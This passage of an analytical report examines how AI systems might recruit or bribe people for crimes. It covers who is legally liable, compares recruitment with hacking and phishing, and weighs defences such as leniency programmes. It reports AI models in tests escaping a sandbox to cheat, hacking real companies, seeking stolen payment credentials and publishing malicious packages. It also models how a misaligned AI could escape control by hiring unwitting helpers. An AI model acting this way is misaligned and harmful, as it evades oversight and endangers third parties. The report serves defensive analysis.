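| No | No | Usually nobody, unless the offence requires only recklessness or negligence |

Only the last row describes a real gap in the criminal law. If an AI system openly offers someone money for a crime and the person accepts, that person is guilty. To leave nobody guilty, the system has to keep its helpers ignorant by giving them small jobs, withholding information and lying.

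#### When a person is behind the plan

A person who uses an agent to look for accomplices can be guilty even if the plan fails. Many legal systems punish solicitation, which means asking or encouraging someone to commit a crime. In England and Wales, the Serious Crime Act 2007 covers encouraging or assisting a crime, whether or not anyone goes on to commit it. Liability for assisting a crime that doesn't go ahead was new, and a 2006 report had recommended it. Krook cites that report when he writes that people who only assist are generally immune in such cases, but this was the law before the Act.

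Krook also relies on an outdated rule for a user who orders one crime and gets a worse one. Under a 1985 decision, a person who took part in one crime could be guilty of a second that they had foreseen as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected this rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now evidence that the person intended to assist the second crime, and a jury has to decide whether they had that intention. A user who ordered a burglary and foresaw that someone might get hurt is therefore somewhat harder to convict of the violence than Krook suggests.

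#### When the helper knows

Bribery law covers an employee who knowingly sells access. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, it is an offence to agree to take a reward for doing one's job improperly, including in a private company. A clerk who accepts $5,000 for handing over a confidential contract commits this offence whether the offer came from a rival firm or from software.

Conspiracy fits less well because it requires an agreement between at least two people, so a clerk who dealt only with an AI agent probably hasn't conspired with anyone. This may not matter much if the clerk has already handed over the contract, because the clerk is then guilty of other offences. It matters more if the police step in before the clerk has done anything beyond agreeing to help.

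#### When no human intended or knew of the crime

Suppose a user tells an agent to find cheap laptops, and without the user's knowledge the agent arranges a theft using four unwitting workers. The user and the workers weren't dishonest, so none of them is guilty of theft. Fraud and bribery also tend to require dishonesty or intent.

Some offences, such as criminal damage, require only recklessness, which in English law means unreasonably taking a risk one is aware of. A user who had watched an agent break things before and told it to do "whatever it takes" might be guilty if the agent hired someone to knock down a neighbour's fence. Criminal negligence is enough for fewer offences, and in England it mostly applies when someone dies.

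The company that lost its laptops could still sue for negligence. It would have to show that the user or developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable loss. According to Krook and JURIST, foreseeability is a major obstacle because an agent can take steps that neither its developer nor its user could have predicted.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because English courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. A developer that sells an agent with a payment account could reasonably foresee that it might sometimes obtain things unlawfully, especially after the incidents of 2026, even if nobody could have predicted a theft involving a loading bay and four gig workers. As Krook acknowledges, each well-publicised incident makes the next one easier to foresee. The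 gap in civil law should therefore shrink over time, although victims may still struggle to prove what went wrong inside the agent.

### Proposals for users and developers

Krook rejects punishing AI agents themselves and would rather extend the responsibility of the people around them. If a court banned one copy of a model, a user could open another. Banning the whole model would also punish every copy that had done nothing wrong.

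He compares a user's agent to an escaped animal. Similarly, Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even if they didn't intend it (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

Liability under Britain's Animals Act 1971 depends on the kind of animal. The keeper of a tiger has to pay for the damage it does even if it had always been gentle, because tigers belong to a dangerous species. The keeper of a dog is generally liable only if they knew about the trait that made that dog dangerous. Krook's version treats agents more like dogs, because it requires the user to know that the agent is dangerous. A user whose agent had never misbehaved would usually owe nothing, so the gap would remain in the case that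 most worried Krook.

He also discusses making it a crime to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to bypass its developer's safeguards. He admits that this could criminalize the work of legitimate researchers, and his introduction limits the proposal to people who bypass safeguards knowingly. Such a law wouldn't help when an agent goes wrong and no one has tampered with it.

Krook suggests borrowing an Australian approach, "systems intentionality", for developers. Under it, a court infers a company's state of mind from its policies and practices, so it doesn't have to find one employee who knew everything. A developer that released agents with payment accounts and never tested what they would buy might count as reckless. He would also make developers strictly liable (liable without proof of intent or negligence) for large-scale harm to society, as with chemical leaks.

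Ordinary negligence may go further than he expects. He cites a well-known formula under which a developer is negligent if

*P* × *L* > *B*

where *P* is the chance of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Krook describes *B* as the expected usefulness of the activity, and worries that developers will point to the enormous benefits of AI. But in the formula's original use, by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, *B* was the cost of the precaution. Suppose a $2 million monitoring system would prevent a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so leaving the system out is negligent even if the product is worth $10 billion. The product's value would be a defence only if the precaution would destroy much of it.

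### Should workers be liable for what they could not know?

In his introduction and conclusion, Krook proposes strict liability for workers as well, for risks that are common knowledge. In his discussion of workers, he takes the milder position that they should be guilty only if they knew the essential facts. He adds that courts might develop a duty to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. For example, a worker who accepted a huge transfer of money from an agent without asking questions might be negligent.

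The milder version is much easier to defend. A worker who had no way to discover the plan could only have avoided liability by refusing the job, which weakens the usual argument that strict liability makes people more careful. Suppose one in 10,000 photography jobs secretly served a crime, and each photographer involved faced a $50,000 penalty. The expected penalty would be $5 a job, a fifth of the pay for a $25 job. Spending an hour investigating each client would cost most workers more than $5 and usually wouldn't reveal anything.

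Strict liability would also punish the person with the least money and information while the planner stayed out of reach. Some planners would welcome this, because a worker who learned the truth afterwards would have a reason to keep quiet. (Leniency for helpers who come forward has the opposite effect.)

Unlike individual helpers, developers and marketplaces can see many transactions, change how their products work, and spread the cost of a rare disaster over millions of customers. That is a reasonable argument for making them pay compensation without proof of fault, but a much weaker one for sending somebody to prison. Krook's proposals don't always separate compensation from criminal punishment.

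### The debate in the United States

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and lawyers and politicians began to argue about who should be held responsible. These cases involved hacking rather than recruiting people, but they raise the same problem of a harmful act that no human intended.

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids knowingly accessing a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the break-ins. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thought the department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, which would leave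 out accidents.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has ruled that under the hacking law a person, not the AI tool, does the "accessing", Techdirt reported in August 2026. The ruling prevents the software from being treated as the offender, but courts still have to decide which person did the accessing. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents for dividing responsibility between the developer and the user, but that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues existing liability law would work better than new rules.

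Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A law limited to hacking might not cover an agent that paid a driver to take the laptops, even though the company would lose its data either way.

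Two broader proposals could cover that case. In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If hiring the driver counted as the model's action, the developer would be liable for the theft even though nobody at the company had intended or foreseen it.

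The SAFE AI Act is not law. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties for violations but didn't mention liability to third parties. A discussion draft existed by 4 December, and the sponsors can still change it before they introduce a bill. If Congress passed it, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues.

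## Recruitment compared with hacking and deception

The bill from Hawley and Murphy would cover only one of the three ways an AI system could get a company's data. The three also differ in cost, speed, reach and how they fail. The table shows how each usually works, although every entry has exceptions.

| | Hacking | Social engineering | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it exploits | A flaw in software, hardware or configuration | A person's false belief or fear | A person's wish for the reward |
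| Cost of the first use | High for an unknown flaw, close to nothing for a weak password | The work of preparing a believable story | The reward, plus the search for someone willing |
| Cost of the hundredth use | Close to nothing until targets fix the flaw | A few cents for a message, more for a long conversation | About the same reward again |
| Speed | Hours or days | Seconds for a click, months for a false romance | Minutes for an errand, weeks for an insider |
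| What it can reach | Data and machines on a network | Whatever the person would give to someone they trust or fear | Data, premises, signatures and physical acts, if the right person accepts |
| Evidence left behind | Computer logs | Messages, call records and the victim's memory | Messages, payments and the helper's memory |
| Who can raise the alarm | Security staff, often after an automatic alert | The target, or anyone who recognises the trick | Anyone who gets the offer, the helper, or a bank |
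| What repairs the weakness | A patch or a corrected setting | Checking who is asking and why | Changing what people gain or risk by helping |

The biggest difference is in cost. An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular program can use it against every company that runs the program, so the hundredth break-in costs little more than computing time. A recruiter still has to pay the hundredth clerk $5,000. Recruitment is also slow when the helper has a lot to lose. Kriuchkov spent about five weeks trying to recruit the Tesla employee, but he failed and was convicted of a crime.

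Recruitment costs more, but it can obtain things that aren't on any network, such as a parcel or a signature. Deception can often obtain them too, since a guard might open a door for a fake inspector as readily as for someone offering a bribe. Recruitment has a clear advantage over deception only when no believable story would persuade the person to help, or when the story would have to hold up for a long time.

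### AI hacking in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the most sophisticated of that year's break-ins during tests. Two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Kahn and Forlini report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (2026) that the models did this to cheat on the test. The attack took one weekend. According to SiliconANGLE, the models used stolen passwords and several zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about.

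Other models broke into systems with much simpler methods. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had mistakenly told the models that they had no internet access, and the models got into the systems of three real organisations using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords, and mentions a similar case at Meta.

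All of these models had instructions to break into something, so the incidents are poor evidence that an AI system would start hacking on its own. They are also mixed evidence about whether one would stop. Gemini stopped once it realised the companies were real. So did an internal Anthropic model, but when Anthropic reran that exercise from various points, the model usually carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

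The incidents are much better evidence of ability. In May, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

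AI tools are also making it faster to find software flaws, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, which summarises the phone company Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the breaches in that study. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that software flaws overtook stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time in the study's 19-year history. The data end in October 2025, before any of these incidents, so they show that hacking was already often succeeding without much help from the newest models.

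### AI-written phishing and phone fraud

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password. The best recent figures on AI-written phishing come from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment in which about 7,700 people received a simulated phishing email as part of a university's security training. Some got a generic email, while others got one that a person or an AI had tailored to them using public information.

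| Type of email | Number delivered | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the emails personalised by AI, because it divides by the number sent.)

Recipients were about 2.6 times as likely to click when AI personalised the email as when the email was generic. Human writers still wrote far better personalised emails than the AI, but they needed nearly 12 hours to write 100. Each AI email took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents, or roughly 30 cents a click. The university's commercial filters flagged only one of 3,949 emails.

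A person who clicks a link might still refuse to type a password on the next page, so a click doesn't always lead to a break-in. On the other hand, Czybik and colleagues deliberately used small models that an attacker could run privately, and a stronger model would probably do better. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an older and much smaller experiment, with 101 people. AI-written emails and emails by human experts both had a 54% click rate, compared with 12% for generic emails.

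In the university results, the people with the most public information about them were the least likely to click, apparently because the AI wrote vaguer emails when it had more material to work with, though they may also have been more careful. Either way, a large-scale campaign is better suited to catching anyone who will click than to catching a particular prominent person.

#### Phone calls

Phone fraud used to require a person on every call. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI voices could replace those people. They had 4,100 American adults listen to or read one of several scam calls. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, rising to 36% when the call was from someone posing as a relative in distress. Participants were answering a survey and did not have to hand over any money.

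The best AI voices were about as persuasive as human ones. The researchers saw the lower cost of AI callers as the main danger. They estimated that a scammer paying US wages would lose $27 an hour on human callers, while three of the AI voices would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour. This small profit leaves out the cost of building the system, and many real scammers don't pay US wages.

Criminals already use cloned voices against more valuable targets. Google Cloud describes attackers who clone executives' voices from recorded speeches and use the clones in calls to company help desks.

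#### Longer deceptions

Recruitment might have an advantage over deception in long relationships, where people have more time to discover a lie. But *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI can deceive people for at least a week without being much worse at it than a person. In the study, 22 participants spent a week chatting with what they had been told were two people, but one was an AI. At the end, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked. The sample was small, so these percentages probably represent only ten people and four people. Participants also trusted the AI significantly more than the human.

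AI-written deception may make it harder for an AI system to bribe people, even when it intends to pay. Its emails would look much like those of a fraudster who promises money and never pays, and people who have received many fake offers may not believe a real one.

### Who notices, and how soon

Recruitment, hacking and deception all leave evidence, but different people can see it. Investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the logs of the Hugging Face attack, far more detail than a clerk could remember from a conversation. But logs help only if someone reads them. In the AISI exercise, the agents' misbehaviour began on 25 July, but UK AISI didn't discover it until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. The institute then stopped every run within an hour.

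People targeted by deception can report it, and many do. When Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Phish Out of Water*, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 50,000 Walmart employees, 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. Under the simple model of recruitment, a recruiter who got acceptances and reports in that ratio would have a 30% chance of getting one helper before the first report, and a 0.2% chance of getting five.

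Phishing still works despite this ratio because it is quick. A fraudster can send 50,000 emails at once, and at the Walmart rate about 3,600 people would click, many of them before anyone had acted on a report. A briber usually has to discuss the task, agree on a price and wait for the helper to do it. The same reporting rate is therefore much more dangerous for a recruiter, at least for jobs that take more than a few minutes. Nobody knows whether employees would report a bribe more or less often than a phishing email.

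Once an insider has agreed, recruitment can become very hard to see. A clerk who opens a file that they open every day leaves a log entry that looks like ordinary work. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, gives some idea of how long this kind of access can last. Intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, but the median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Those workers are an example of deception, because the employer doesn't know whom it has hired. Still, legitimate access seems to matter more for staying hidden than whether the person lied to get it or was bribed to misuse it.

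### Can anyone patch the wish for money?

Companies can defend against recruitment, although they can't remove their employees' wish for money the way they can patch a software flaw.

However, patching is less reliable than this suggests. A patch protects only the organisations that install it, and the median time to install one rose in a year from 32 days, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*, to 43 days. Patches also don't stop attackers from guessing a weak password.

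Security training, the usual remedy for deception, is even weaker. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-month randomised experiment in which they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. Recently completing the annual training course made no significant difference to whether employees fell for the emails, and the researchers concluded that the usual training had limited value.

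A developer can write a patch once and send it to every customer. This is a big advantage over defenses against bribery, because each employer has to deal with its own staff.

But an employer doesn't have to remove the wish for money. It only has to make the bribe a bad deal. Take the clerk who saw a 90% chance of being paid, a 5% chance of losing $40,000 and a moral cost of $1,500. Under the acceptance rule, the smallest bribe that this clerk would take is

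($2,000 + $1,500) / 0.9 ≈ $3,900

Suppose the document is worth $7,000 to the recruiter, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. If the employer raises the chance of detection to 10%, the clerk's price rises to about $6,100. At 12% it reaches $7,000. Above that, no bribe would be acceptable to both sides, and the recruiter has to look elsewhere even though the clerk wants money as much as before.

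Better pay and harsher penalties also raise the clerk's price, because the clerk has more to lose, but used alone they have to be very large. With the chance of detection still at 5%, the clerk would have to stand to lose $96,000 instead of $40,000 before the deal was no longer worth making. The clerk's expected loss is the chance of detection multiplied by the amount at stake, so a good salary gives little protection in an office that rarely checks its clerks' work.

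There is evidence that oversight works. The economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Where the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. A good deal of money still disappeared, and the study measured theft by local officials rather than bribery by an outsider.

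The claim about patches is closer to the truth when the stakes are very high. Even if detection were certain, the clerk's price would rise only to about $46,000. A recruiter that valued the document at $10 million could easily pay that, provided it got what it wanted before anyone intervened. A long prison sentence would give the clerk more to lose, but some people would still accept for a large enough sum, or because they didn't expect to be caught. An employer with secrets that valuable can't rely on making the bribe a bad deal, so it has to ensure that no one person can hand them over.

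### Does a bargain survive the truth?

People also argue that recruitment is more durable than deception, because a bribed employee has no lie left to discover.

The durability of a bargain matters only when the recruiter needs help repeatedly or needs the helper to keep quiet afterwards. It often makes no difference for a single act. Someone who clicks on a link and realises the mistake a minute later can warn the security team, but can't take back the click.

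Even then, a lie can last a long time if nobody checks it. Gressel and colleagues describe romance scam victims who kept believing in their supposed partners for weeks or months while investing ever larger sums.

The bargain can also fail if the helper later learns something they didn't know when they agreed. A clerk who sold a contract to someone they took for a rival firm might be horrified to learn that the buyer was an AI system trying to escape its developer's control. In the acceptance rule, that discovery would raise the moral cost of the next job. To keep any later discovery from ending the bargain, a recruiter would have to tell the helper everything at the start, and most people would presumably refuse to help with the worst plans.

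A helper who knows the full plan can also expose it. The Tesla employee understood the offer and reported it. A helper who has already taken part has more reason to keep quiet, but can still confess, perhaps in return for a lighter sentence, and could tell the police far more than someone who photographed a doorway without knowing why.

A knowing helper can demand more money too. Suppose the clerk sells the recruiter one document a month for $5,000, and each is worth $7,000 to the recruiter. Once the recruiter depends on these documents, the clerk can ask for $6,500, and the recruiter is still better off paying. If the clerk also threatens to expose the recruiter, the clerk could demand much more than the documents are worth. An AI system would find it hard to refuse if its developer would switch it off on learning the truth, although the clerk would have to admit to the sale to expose it.

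An unwitting helper can't do this, because they don't know that their silence is worth anything. Their ignorance therefore keeps the reward small, and it also limits what they can reveal. But a recruiter can ask a knowing helper for things that no honest-looking job would include. Which kind of helper is better depends on the plan. An unwitting helper would suit a plan that needs one photograph, while a plan that needs a clerk to copy secret files every month would probably require someone who knew that it was wrong.

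### When would an AI system choose to pay?

An AI system that wanted only results would pay people only if nothing cheaper worked, and cheaper methods often work for anything on a network. AI-written phishing emails cost about 30 cents per click and exploiting a weak password costs nothing, while insiders who betray their employers have typically wanted thousands of dollars. Offering a bribe also reveals that somebody is trying to obtain the data, whereas a phishing email may look like ordinary spam.

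The cost of hacking limits how large a bribe is worth paying. If a system could break in and copy the document for $2,000, including the risk of getting caught, it wouldn't pay a clerk more than that for the same document. This clerk wouldn't accept less than about $3,900, so there would be no deal. As AI makes hacking cheaper, fewer bribes for digital access should be worth paying, even if people are just as willing to take them.

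Bribing a company's employees would become worthwhile again if the company fixed its security flaws quickly enough to make it harder to hack than it is today. Defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find those flaws. For now, organisations patch slowly, which suggests that most are a long way from that point.

Real attackers use a mixture of routes even when the target is digital. In Mandiant's data for 2025, software flaws were the most common route, at 32% of intrusions, followed by voice phishing at 11%, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For attacks on cloud services, where data sits on another company's computers, SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing accounted for 23%, insiders for 14% and software flaws for only 6%. "Insiders" probably includes people with false identities and employees acting for their own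 reasons, so the share who took bribes is probably lower than 14%. Still, the figures show that people remain a useful route into well-built systems with many users, even when hacking is easy.

Paying people keeps its use mainly for three things that hacking alone is bad at getting.

Until robots are common, an AI system needs people to carry, build or burn things for it, but it has to bribe them only when the act looks wrong to them.

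An AI system generally can't sign a lease or open a bank account in its own name, because these require a person or a company. It can steal or invent an identity, but this may fail when someone asks to see the person. A real person paid to sign can appear when asked, but investigators can use the signature to find that person, who can serve as a witness.

Some organisations keep their most sensitive computers off the internet. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges before its discovery in 2010, probably reached its target on a removable drive that somebody had carried inside. That person might have been a recruit or might not have known what was on the drive. An attacker would therefore need some kind of help from a person to reach an isolated computer, but wouldn't necessarily have to bribe anyone.

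In all three cases, deception is a closer alternative to recruitment than hacking is. Even a system with a budget would probably try a free lie before an expensive bribe, unless it expected the person to check its story. The fake identities in the AISI exercise are an example of such a lie.

### Combining the routes

Real operations often combine recruitment, hacking and deception, using one to supply what another lacks, although treating them as alternatives is useful for comparing their costs. At Coinbase, criminals bribed support agents for customer records, then used the records to make their lies to customers more convincing. The group behind the Tesla plot already had malware and planned to pay an employee to get it past the company's defences.

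Romance scams make money through deception, but they also depend on coerced workers and paid specialists. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams, most of them trafficking survivors. The interviewees described compounds where gangs buy identities for $70 to $100 to set up false profiles, and force workers to spend weeks winning strangers' trust. Senior staff then persuade the victims to invest on fraudulent websites, launderers move the money, and managers secure protection from local authorities.

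In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the early work of finding and talking to victims. Gressel and colleagues think AI could easily do this work. The other 13% included managers, money launderers and technical staff. If that is typical, automation would replace most of the workers in such a business but leave many of the roles that require someone who can be paid and trusted. An AI system that ran a similar fraud to fund itself would have much the same need for such people.

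Criminal groups also buy help from each other. One group often breaks into a network and passes access to another, and Mandiant found that this handover now takes a median of 22 seconds. An AI system that was poor at hacking could in principle pay for a break-in, while one that was good at it could sell access and use the money to hire people for physical jobs. Either way, it would be dealing with criminals, who have their own reasons to avoid the police and might cheat it.

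The closest an AI agent is known to have come to combining theft with payment was in one of Anthropic's security exercises. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. It needed an email address to create an account, and the email provider required a phone number. Anthropic reports that the model tried to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency so that it could pay for a number. This was the plan Shulman described, in which a system steals money and then pays for what it needs, although the model would have been buying from a service rather than recruiting a person.

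Every attempt to get money failed. The model then found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one that belonged to a security company. The model used passwords it obtained from that system to get into the company's database.

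## Defences that change what people gain or risk

An employer can't stop an AI system from making its staff an offer, but it can make the deal worse for either side. Under the acceptance rule, the helper weighs the expected payment against the risk of punishment and any moral objections. The recruiter has to get something worth more than it pays. Defenders can change any of these factors, and one of the more dependable ways is to limit what any single employee has to sell.

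### Lowering what one helper can deliver

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. Banks use this rule for large transfers and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons. Many software projects similarly require someone other than the author to review new code before it is accepted.

Suppose an office has 20 clerks, and each independently has a 2% chance of being willing to take a certain bribe. The chance that at least one clerk is willing is 33%, but the chance that at least two are willing is only 6%. The recruiter would also have to find both of them, and each extra clerk approached could report the attempt.

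Real offices are less safe than this if the willing clerks are friends or share a grievance. A bribed clerk might also get the second approval by lying to a colleague, or the colleague might approve everything without reading it. The rule also has to require separate people, not just separate accounts. The Mythos 5 agent that pressured a software maintainer had already invented several identities, and a project that gave one of them reviewing rights would have lost the protection of a second reviewer.

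If a second approval takes five minutes and an office needs 200 a day, these approvals add nearly 17 hours of work a day, so most organisations require them only for a few important acts.

For everything else, they can limit what each employee can open. In the earlier example, the document was worth $7,000 to a recruiter, and the clerk wouldn't sell it for less than about $3,900. If the clerk could open only half of it, and that half was worth $3,000 to the recruiter, the recruiter wouldn't pay enough for the clerk to accept. A company could similarly let support agents open a customer's record only while that customer has a pending request.

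Such limits have to be tight to help much. Bribed agents took data on fewer than 1% of Coinbase's monthly transacting customers, yet the company estimated that the theft could cost it up to $400 million, according to Fortune's *Coinbase puts $20 million bounty on crooks who tried to extort firm* (2025). But very tight limits will eventually lock out someone who urgently needs a file for honest reasons.

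### Making helpers harder to pay

Requiring a recruiter to prove its identity before it can pay anyone limits the ways it can pay and gives investigators a name to start from. This lowers the helper's expected payment and raises the chance of detection.

When Mehta and Deshkumar studied RentAHuman, it offered identity verification for workers, although clients were the ones who needed checking. Workers' profiles could carry verification badges, but workers had no reliable way to tell what kind of client they were dealing with. Checks on clients look feasible there because only 13 of the 303 listings were priced in cryptocurrency. The rest were priced in dollars or euros, although a client can advertise in dollars and pay in something else.

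An agent that uses its owner's payment account would pass an identity check, because the owner is real. The check would still help the police afterwards, because they would know whom to question. A recruiter using a stolen identity or a money mule could also pass. Honest clients would have to complete the extra paperwork.

Spending limits instead cap the reward. If an agent could spend no more than $200 a day without its user's approval, it would need 25 days to pay a $5,000 bribe, but it could still pay for eight jobs a day at the marketplace's median price of $25. Spending limits are much better suited to protecting insiders from bribes than to stopping an agent from hiring strangers for errands.

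Mehta and Deshkumar also propose limiting how fast each account can post jobs, and requiring a person to approve listings with many places, unusual prices or a risky category. A speed limit would have slowed the accounts that posted jobs in bursts, but it wouldn't hinder a recruiter that needed only one photographer. Closing the site wouldn't help if another opened, and earlier research they cite found that anonymous criminal markets reliably reappear after the police shut them down.

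### Making it riskier to help

Better pay gives employees more to lose. In a laboratory experiment by van Veldhuizen, participants played public officials who could take a bribe and then choose an action that helped the briber at a charity's expense. Experienced officials on low wages accepted 91% of bribes, and those on high wages accepted 38%.

That is a large effect, but a 38% acceptance rate for bribes is still high. Raising pay is also an expensive defence, because the employer has to pay everybody more to deter a few. A raise of $5,000 for each of 1,000 employees costs $5 million a year.

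Encouraging people to report offers is probably easier than persuading them to refuse. In the simple model of recruitment, where 5% of people accept and 1% report, a recruiter has a 40% chance of getting five helpers before the first report. If 2% report, the chance falls to 19%, and if 5% do, to 3%. Halving the number of people who accept would have the same effect as doubling the number who report. But doubling the reports requires one more person in every 100 to report, while halving the acceptances requires persuading two or three people who want the money to refuse it.

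#### What cartels show about confession

Competition authorities have a lot of experience getting conspirators to betray each other. A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess gets a reduced punishment or none.

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) tested such programmes on 390 people in Stockholm and Rome. Each participant played a firm and set prices over many rounds against one anonymous rival. Each player earned 100 points a round if both charged the competitive price, and 180 if both charged the most profitable joint price. A player who undercut the joint price could earn 296 and leave the other with 20.

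Two players who agreed to discuss prices counted as a cartel. In every version except the one with no cartel law, they risked a fine, and either could report the cartel. A player could report secretly while undercutting the other, or openly once both had seen the prices.

| Rules | Pairs forming a new cartel, per round | Rounds with a cartel in place | Cartels that a member reported, per round | Average price |
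|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cartel law | 72% | 96% | not possible | 4.9 |
| Fines only | 32% | 58% | 9% | 5.3 |
| Fines, with leniency for reporting | 18% | 26% | 51% | 4.8 |
| Fines, with a reward for reporting | 22% | 23% | 94% | 4.0 |

Leniency cut the time pairs spent in cartels by more than half compared with fines alone. Adding rewards didn't reduce it significantly further, but members reported nearly every cartel that formed. Players tried to start cartels somewhat more often when there was a reward, mainly so they could betray the other player and collect it. A recruiter facing such rewards would have to consider that its most eager helper might only want the reward for reporting it.

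The effects lasted, too. Under leniency, pairs almost never formed another cartel after one of them had secretly reported the first.

Average prices were higher with fines alone than with no law at all, because some players reported a partner who had undercut them, even though they had to pay a fine themselves. The threat of exposure helped hold the remaining cartels together. An AI system could use the same threat against a clerk who wanted to stop selling documents. Leniency would weaken the threat, since the clerk could confess first.

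#### When only one side can confess

Either member of a cartel can go to the authorities, but a misaligned AI system that has bribed a clerk presumably won't. In the bribery experiment in *Reward self-reporting to deter corruption* (Abbink and Wu, 2017), rewards for reporting were highly effective when both the briber and the official could claim them, but did not significantly deter corruption when only one of them could. The rewards worked best when people were unsure whether they would meet again, a situation closer to hiring a stranger for one job than to buying a document from the same clerk every month.

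Leniency is more promising when a plan needs several helpers, because any of them can report the others. The clerk who expected $4,500 from a bribe faced a 5% chance of losing $40,000. If four other helpers know about the clerk and each has a 5% chance of confessing, the clerk's chance of getting caught rises to about 23% and the expected loss to about $9,000, so the clerk should refuse. A recruiter can avoid this by keeping its helpers from learning about each other, which is easy for an AI agent that deals with each of them online.

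Leniency can also make people more willing to take a bribe, because they may expect a later confession to wipe out the punishment. Authorities can reduce this problem by forgiving only the first person who confesses and by taking back the money.

#### Does leniency work outside the laboratory?

The evidence from real cartels is weaker, mostly because nobody can count undetected cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, analysed 20 years of American cases and found a pattern consistent with leniency improving detection and deterrence. Bigoni and colleagues mention a similar study of the European Union's 1996 programme that found no significant increase in deterrence.

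In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. A stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on when cartels broke up, but it had some association with fewer new cartels.

Leniency also attracts fewer applicants than it once did. Applications in OECD countries, which are mostly rich economies, fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). They then recovered strongly before falling again in 2024. The OECD's yearly changes for a wider group of countries imply that applications in 2024 were still more than a third below their 2015 level.

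The drop could mean that leniency had deterred people from forming cartels, and the pandemic clearly played a part. But the OECD also suggests that firms may fear private lawsuits, which leniency often doesn't protect them from. A clerk could face the same problem, since a promise not to prosecute is worth less if the employer can still sue the clerk for everything the leak cost.

#### Paying people who report

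Some governments pay people who report other people's crimes. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of what the government recovers.

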